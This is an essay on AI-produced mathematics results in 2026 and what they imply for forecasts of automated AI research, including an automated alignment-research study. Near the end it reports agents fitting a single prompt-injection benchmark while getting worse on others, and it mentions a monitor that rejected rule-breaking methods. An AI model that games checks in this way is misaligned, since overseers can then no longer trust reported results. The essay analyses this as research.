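People soon found simpler proofs. Fortnow recommends starting with one that Ryan O'Donnell posted within days, and Shiva Kintali posted another. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released a month later. Mazor and Pass write that the main ideas are their own, and that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and proof approaches. However, they already knew that a refutation was possible, which was a large hint. Anyone who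 had given it a one-in-a-thousand chance gained about ten bits of information from learning this. Still, a result that people can reprove in 18 pages probably rests on a short idea.

### Linear programming and the simplex method

On 24 November, OpenAI released the first known strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which its model had found. Linear programming is the problem of making some quantity, such as profit, as large as possible when all the constraints are linear inequalities. Since 1979, mathematicians had known algorithms that need a modest number of arithmetic steps, but the number grows with the length of the figures in the problem. A problem with 10 unknowns and 20 constraints may take more steps if its prices have 50 digits than if they have two. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the maximum number of steps depends only on the numbers of unknowns and constraints.

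Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimization. The other concerns the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs. The limits in a linear program enclose a many-sided solid, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. On a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, any two corners are at most three steps apart. Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough for a solid with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a solid that needs about 5% more. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that the number of steps needed is always at most some polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's model disproved it, so a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't be fast on every problem.

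Huiberts expects little practical effect. She cites an AI system's figure of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest solid in the construction. Real programs also depart from the textbook method, for example by shifting the limits slightly before starting, as many do. Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with shifted limits, so the disproof means that this trick provably helps. The machine's result explained a heuristic that people already used, rather than supplying a new one.

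These problems hadn't been neglected, unlike the packing problems on which FunSearch beat Best Fit. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running two Polymath projects, open online collaborations between mathematicians. The first, in 2010, tackled the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The second, in 2015 and 2016, tackled the sunflower conjecture, which is about how many sets you can collect before three of them share exactly the same elements with each other. OpenAI's papers of 24 November settled both conjectures.

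Experts had not yet judged the methods when Kalai and Huiberts wrote. Huiberts had not read the Hirsch proof and believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. The mathematician Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar to study the results. For now, the strongly polynomial algorithm is evidence that a machine can solve a famous problem about algorithms, but not that it used a new method.

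### Unit distances and Gowers's "nose"

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May made unexpected use of algebraic number theory, and mathematicians have examined it more thoroughly than most machine results. Tsimerman had failed to build such a counterexample himself, and Bloom thought people had learned from the proof where else to look. Gowers, who also assessed it, returned to the subject in a long post on 12 August, after OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems.

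The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* (2026) summarizes Gowers's argument. He called the results extraordinarily impressive, and one of them solved a problem in Ramsey theory that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. But he argued that almost all of the most celebrated machine results were counterexamples, including the unit distance result. Models could also prove difficult statements, he wrote, but their strongest proofs did not match their strongest disproofs.

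Gowers had already suggested that a machine could find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. In the August post, he listed eight ways in which mathematicians look for examples. Four of them reward broad knowledge and many attempts:

- trying standard examples
- building the object step by step
- picking one at random
- picking a generic one.

Three others depend on judging whether the current approach is worth continuing. A mathematician might leave parts of the object undefined and fill them in as the proof requires, try to prove the opposite and see where the attempt fails, or repair one failed guess after another.

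Gowers calls this judgement a "nose". It is a heuristic in the sense used here, because you use it to decide which branches of a search to abandon. He often found that GPT-5.6 Pro lacked it. The model would report that it had reduced a question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but after five such reports there had been no progress.

He gave two reasons why a model might not develop a nose for unpromising approaches by itself. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they give a model almost no record of what people abandoned or why. And a system fast enough to try everything gains little by learning what to skip.

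### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems out of about 4,000 that the model attempted, a success rate of 9%. Other counts differ slightly because OpenAI is revising the collection. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

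Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the rest are general proofs, so these models are good at more than finding counterexamples. Gowers was talking about the most celebrated results, but the balance has shifted there too. These are some of the best-known results since October.

| Result | Released | Company | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | OpenAI | Proof |
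| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | 6 October | OpenAI | Proof |
| Faster 3-SAT | 26 October | OpenAI, Anthropic | Algorithm |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic | Proof |
| Valiant's conjecture on the permanent | 23 November | Anthropic, OpenAI | Proof |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 24 November | OpenAI | Counterexample |
| Linear programming | 24 November | OpenAI | Algorithm |
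| Sunflower conjecture | 24 November | OpenAI | Proof |

The 3-SAT algorithm also refuted a widely held belief, so it could count as a counterexample. Even so, Gowers's comparison between the strongest proofs and the strongest disproofs no longer holds.

His point about the nose is harder to test. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or $100 to $1,000. That is far too little to try everything, so the model must have been choosing its attempts well. But it may also have benefited from having many problems to try. A model that makes a short attempt at each of 4,000 problems will solve the ones where its early ideas work, without having to know when to give up on the others. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total comes to between about $1,000 and $11,000 per solved problem.

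People would need to see the model's attempts to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the problems. For the others, only the finished proofs are available.

Many of the results are about algorithms. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on Fortnow's website, includes 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One group lowers the time to multiply n × n matrices to roughly n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Another is about Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The usual method takes about 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(0.49n), which is half as many when n is 100 if the hidden constants are equal. Scott Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse* covers two more algorithms, one for multiplying integers and one for computing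 Fourier transforms, that take very slightly fewer than n log n steps.

The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem concerns whether any algorithm can decide if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. To extend that result to fractions, they had tried without success to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a particular kind of formula. The model's proof avoids that step.

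The same proof relies on two other new results from the release, and four papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann proof. So these models can build on their own theorems, which Haase thought a discovery program must do. This doesn't show that they are building on their own concepts.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns certain zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that their real parts are all 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's 199-page proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip has no zeros. The number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted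 value by at most about x^(7/8). If x is 10^80, that is about 10^70, compared with about 10^40 under the full hypothesis.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports the views of number theorists who had worked through the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. The proof connects old concepts in ways that nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

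Radziwiłł and Dunn pioneered some of the techniques that the proof uses. That makes them good judges of which parts are old, though it may also draw their attention to the familiar parts. Leech and colleagues sum up the proof's originality as "nothing much", with a question mark, but also note that it contains a new sieve. A sieve is a method for estimating how many numbers are left after removing those that fail certain tests, such as multiples of small primes. The paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

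These descriptions don't conflict. A sieve can be new even if every step in its derivation is familiar, just as the gap rule for bin packing was new although it contained Best Fit. The sieve is still a recombination, but it also gives people a named tool they could use again. The proof is evidence against an assumption common on both sides of the debate, that a famous problem stays unsolved because the right concept is missing. In this case the concepts had existed for years, but people had not connected them.

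Gowers proposed a harder test. He will accept that machines have closed the gap when one produces a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points you can choose in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, without any three lying on a line. Earlier upper limits were only slightly below 3^n, the number of points in the whole grid. The new method cut the limit to about 2.76^n, and it was unlike anything Gowers had considered trying. By Dunn's description, the quasi-Riemann proof doesn't pass this test. The 3-SAT algorithm is a better candidate, but Fortnow doesn't say how novel he thinks its method is.

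### Seventeen million lines

Within seven weeks, Alpöge and Claude had superseded the quasi-Riemann result by proving the Riemann hypothesis itself. Their proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 24 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line.

People can know that the proof is correct without reading it all, as long as they check that its final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. For the quasi-Riemann proof, that statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's public library. But there is not yet an account of the full proof that people can follow. Dunn could call the October proof a synthesis because he and others had analyzed its parts. Nobody can yet say whether the machine combined old ideas, found a new one or carried out an enormous calculation in the November proof.

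How much Alpöge himself contributed is also unclear. Anthropic attributes the core 3-SAT algorithm to a model working with no human input, but Alpöge, a number theorist, found the proof with Claude and may have supplied anything from a single prompt to the whole strategy. The prompts and transcripts would show which, and his account of what he suggested would help. If he picked the approach, the proof is weaker evidence that machines can find new methods, as with the results for which experts gave AlphaEvolve hints.

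The Lean code might reveal some of the ideas. Lean records which statements each proof depends on, so a program could list every definition that isn't in the public library and count how many later lemmas use it. Most would probably be like LEGO-Prover's lemmas, written for one purpose and used once. A new definition that thousands of lemmas rely on would be a good candidate for a new concept, and number theorists could start reading there.

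Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as an algebraic counterpart of the question whether P equals NP. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large grid can be computed efficiently using additions and multiplications, and Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent cannot.

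Anthropic showed that any recipe for an n × n grid needs at least about e^((log n)^(4/3)) steps, and OpenAI showed a lower limit of about e^((log n)^(5/4)). If log n is 1,000 and we ignore constants, these are e^10,000 and e^5,623, or roughly n^10 and n^5.6. The limits differ, so the two models did not simply write down the same argument. If specialists find the same central idea in both proofs, that would suggest the idea was already easy to reach from the existing literature. Two quite different ideas would be better evidence that the models can devise their own approaches.

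### Whether anyone reuses the techniques

A technique counts as a method once people use it for something it wasn't designed for. Most of the early follow-ups to the 3-SAT algorithms use only the result. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), for example, relies on how fast the machine's algorithm is, but not on how it works. The paper recovers most of the lower limits on running time that people had derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It replaces that hypothesis with a weaker assumption from 1990, that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^0.99), or with any other power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this assumption, because the exponent in their running time, n/√(log n), is still larger than n^0.99 when n is large enough. The recovered limits are only slightly weaker. For one routing problem on maps, the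 old hypothesis ruled out anything substantially faster than 2^√n, while the 1990 assumption rules out 2^(n^0.49).

Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, reuse the techniques themselves. They study a protocol in which a powerful computer, the prover, convinces a weaker one, the verifier, that a puzzle with n switches has exactly K good settings. The verifier does little work, but the standard prover needs about 2^n steps. A faster way of counting good settings doesn't directly speed up the prover, because the verifier replaces switches with arbitrary numbers. For example, the rule "switch 1 or switch 2" has the score s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂. If the verifier sets s₁ to 2, the score is 2 when switch 2 is off and 1 when it is on, so the prover has to add up products of such numbers instead of counting settings.

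Goenka and Jhanwar noticed that the methods in both companies' papers also work with weights like these. They used individual lemmas from each paper to obtain a prover that takes about 2^(Cn/√(log n)) steps on puzzles with few rules per switch. This is reuse by people who had no part in the original work, although the new problem is closely related to the old one.

Dias and Lima also treat OpenAI's dial as a method, by proving limits on what it can do. To cut the link between a rule and a switch, the switch's weight in the rule has to be 1 at T = 0 and 0 at the chosen position. The weight is a polynomial, so it can reach zero at only a few positions. The weight 1 − T, for instance, is zero only at T = 1. Adding more zeros makes the curve more complicated, so the algorithm needs more information to reconstruct it. As a result, at some position only a few links can be cut, and the puzzle won't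 split there.

For random puzzles, this form of the method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. That is far fewer than OpenAI's algorithm takes, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. The limit doesn't apply to the sharper versions, which use parity checks or networks of tables. Researchers have proved similar limits for the laser method, a long-standing technique for designing matrix multiplication algorithms. They usually prove such limits only for techniques they expect people to keep using.

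Reuse of the other results is harder to assess so soon. Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up to the quasi-Riemann proof, but a paper can cite a theorem without using the sieve that proved it. The obstacles that Sawin found may limit reuse of the unit distance construction.

A stronger test of the machine's idea would be whether it transfers to a problem with quite different rules, such as the travelling salesman problem, which is on Fortnow's list of what the 3-SAT algorithm can't do. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to improve on the best known method, which takes roughly 2^n steps. The idea would have transferred if someone used it to build a family of route-planning problems with its own adjustable parameter and beat 2^n.

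## What the evidence implies for forecasts of automated research

If the idea behind the 3-SAT algorithm turns out to work on other problems, people will have a new research method that a machine found. How often this happens matters for forecasting how quickly AI will take over research. Forecasters disagree partly because they make different guesses about what research consists of. Some think it is mostly joining known ideas and running experiments, which machines already do a lot. Others think progress depends on a small supply of new concepts, or on computing power, which clever researchers can't make up for.

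### A toy calculation

Suppose AI made 80% of the work in a research project 20 times faster and left the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 24 days (4 for the first part and 20 for the second), making it about 4.2 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the second would still take 20 days, so the project could never be more than 5 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 20 times faster | Upper limit |
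|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 20 |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the table shows that two people can agree exactly on how good machines are at recombination and still make very different forecasts if one thinks 20% of research resists automation and the other thinks 5%.

It also shows why new ideas would matter so much. If a machine could double the speed of the resistant 20%, the project would take 14 days, a speed-up of about 7. That is more than making the other 80% instantaneous could achieve.

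The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they probably won't. If recombination takes almost no effort, people will take on more projects that require only recombination. OpenAI did something like this in October, when its model attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved some of them.

### When research speeds itself up

AI research is a special case because better AI can do more of the next round of research. The research group Forethought and others have modelled this loop, assuming that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The result depends on the returns to software research, usually called r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

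Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research the same computers can do. But improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling also takes more research. If r is 2, the effort needed for each doubling is about 1.41 times the effort for the one before, while the researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41/2, or about 71%, as long as the last. In general, the ratio is 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes six months, the next three go like this:

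| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. When r is 2, the model reaches infinite efficiency in less than two years. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. The forecasts differ on whether r is above 1 now and how long it would stay there.

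The main objection is that AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. If you double the number of AI researchers but not the computers, many of them will wait for results. If doubling the researchers makes research only 1.41 times faster, r has to be above 2, instead of above 1, for progress to accelerate. If experiments were the only constraint, extra researchers would add nothing and progress would not accelerate.

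One reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models first, but the results can be misleading because some improvements help small models much more than large ones.

### Novelty and success among automated researchers

An experiment from August 2026 tests how much automated research depends on human ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct bad behaviour in small language models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, lying under pressure and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, the process went like this:

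1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five researcher agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions as training data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
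5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for all five agents to see. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the evaluation measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score 60%, but one that closed 90% and 0% would score zero.

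Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The best machine method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the machine's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

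Thirty searches started from a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to choose a direction for them on this task.

Three language models with web search rated the novelty of the ideas on two scales from 1 to 100. Dissimilarity measures how much the training method differs from anything published, and surprise measures how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it. An obvious idea that no one has published can score high on dissimilarity and low on surprise.

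| Ideas | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (30) | 45 | 42 |
| Typical machine ideas (30) | 37 | 33 |
| Winning machine ideas (7) | 42 | 36 |

On the surprise scale, scores from 21 to 40 mean an obvious combination of standard techniques, and scores from 41 to 60 mean an adaptation that is not immediately obvious. The judges put the human ideas just inside the higher band and the machine ideas below it. The winning machine ideas scored a little higher than the typical ones, but seven winners are too few to show that novelty helped. The human ideas were the most novel but did worse, which may be because they had only a single attempt.

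A better test is to require novelty. The team repeated two of the searches but let the agents train a method only if a judge scored it above 60 for surprise. In the search on agreeing with mistaken beliefs, the winning method closed 34% of the gap with this filter and 23% without it. In the search on seeking power, the winning method closed 41% either way.

The team then tested the models with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The novel power-seeking method did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for mistaken beliefs did worse. These results come from one filtered search for each behaviour, and they suggest that novel methods are risky but sometimes better.

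On their own, the agents mostly reused popular methods. For power seeking, 95% of their methods belonged to one established family of techniques, and for mistaken beliefs, 98% used one basic approach. In a separate test on disguised harmful requests, some teams gave each of their five agents a different human idea to start from. Their methods were more varied than other teams' at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and their final scores were no better.

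The study also includes a small version of the feedback loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic had already given the early version some relevant training, and the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit used to measure the result.

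### What the AI companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any errors in those ratings will affect it.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) also reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

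By the rough toy calculation, Anthropic's research would have gone about 1.35 times faster if Claude had done its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else. For research to have doubled in speed, Claude must also have sped up much of the remaining work, or something else must have contributed.

Outsiders have suggested other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that METR was allowed to share almost none of the relevant data. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

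The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025. Each company's progress has sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If AI agents caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time as its researchers come to rely on agents.

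According to Patel, the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This increase doesn't show how much faster their research went.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's internal measure of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

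Those facts are consistent if writing code is a small part of research. If it took up 30% of researchers' time and AI made it 20 times faster, research overall would go only about 1.4 times faster, and the time people spend steering the AI would reduce that further.

A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed in those weeks, or the October report may have measured whether progress was above its trend, while Kavukcuoglu counted AI's contribution to progress that would have been slower without it. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right only if Google DeepMind published its measure for the newest models.

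### OpenAI's falling prediction error

A language model learns to predict text during pretraining. Its average error afterward on text it hasn't seen is called its loss, or log-perplexity. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that companies should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards.

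According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing the breakthroughs in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of text rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

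So a lot depends on why the loss is falling faster. AI may have helped find the improvements, but the commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks people could have found them alone. gw says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could also use computing power that it could not use before. On this account, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the pace should slow once it has.

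Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

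The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster than its earlier trend, but two combined measures of ability have stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain the gap. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, the faster fall in loss is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research in general.

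### Why Patel shortened his forecast

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

He changed his mind because of the progress models made in mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

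Patel accepts that machines have done best in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he argues that the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a proof partly for the concepts it introduces. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. A machine that tried thousands of plausible changes and kept the good ones would therefore be more useful to those companies than to mathematicians.

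His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, already existed. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If that is right, one of the field's most important inventions was a combination of existing ideas that came late. But this is much easier to see in hindsight, as Lenat warned about discoveries in general.

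In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the training text and model recipes typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The improvements in text came largely from better ways of collecting and filtering it. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such changes simply by trying them.

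Patel and Han acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It used small models, which benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do. Better recipes may also have been valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed small size can't show.

### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in the software feedback loop. For the loop to produce a decade of progress in months, AI would have to make many tenfold improvements in how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three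 years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil could accept that r in the simple model is above 1 today and still expect a long wait, if r falls below 1 after a few doublings. The 2026 results in mathematics do little to settle this, because they show that models can find many improvements quickly but not how fast improvements run out when the computers and data stay the same.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and he thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning. Erdil also expects major advances soon, such as AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple tasks like folding laundry at about human speed,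 but he doubts that these abilities will speed up research quickly enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

### How past forecasts did

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. He found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

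Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will slow soon. It is a weaker reason to believe in a feedback loop, because revenue and benchmark scores don't measure how much research AI does. The forecasts are also not independent tests, because they covered the same 18 months and a single unexpected advance in training could have made most of them too low.

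### Whether mathematics is a fair guide to other fields

Proofs can be checked quickly and exactly, but in most fields checks are slower or sometimes give the wrong answer. This matters more when a machine produces many ideas, most of them wrong.

In October, OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted. Suppose a system in another field proposes 100 ideas, of which 9 are right. An exact checker keeps those 9 and rejects the other 91. A checker that also passes one in ten wrong ideas keeps the 9 right ones and about 9 wrong ones. Somebody then has to separate them with a slower test, which adds to the part of research that AI doesn't speed up.

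A machine can also learn to satisfy an imperfect check. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents use a single benchmark to try to protect a model against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack the model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. Larger experiments with disguised harmful requests gave similar results.

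Methods did carry over when the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. So a good set of checks can partly make up for the lack of an exact check. But people had to choose the checks, just as they choose the evaluator in code evolution.

Cindy Wu objected to Patel's forecast, arguing that turning fuzzy goals into measures that a machine can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research already has such measures. One is the loss on unseen text. Others could be how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that improvements in AI tend to be general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

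His reply works best for pretraining, where the loss is close to the goal itself, and less well for making AI systems safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if agents automate safety research that people find hard to supervise, the results could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues expect that safety research may also improve more slowly than research on making models more capable, which gets quicker feedback. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days.

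New concepts are even harder to check, a problem Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. In an interview on Patel's podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one. So even within mathematics, the 2026 results help forecast how well machines will solve stated problems but are a poor guide to how well they will choose concepts.

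AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and fields such as medicine, where a drug trial can take years. A forecaster who wants to extrapolate from mathematics could first estimate what share of a field's work has a quick check that is hard to fool, and apply the 20-fold speed-up only to that share. If the share were 60%, the whole field would go about 2.3 times faster.
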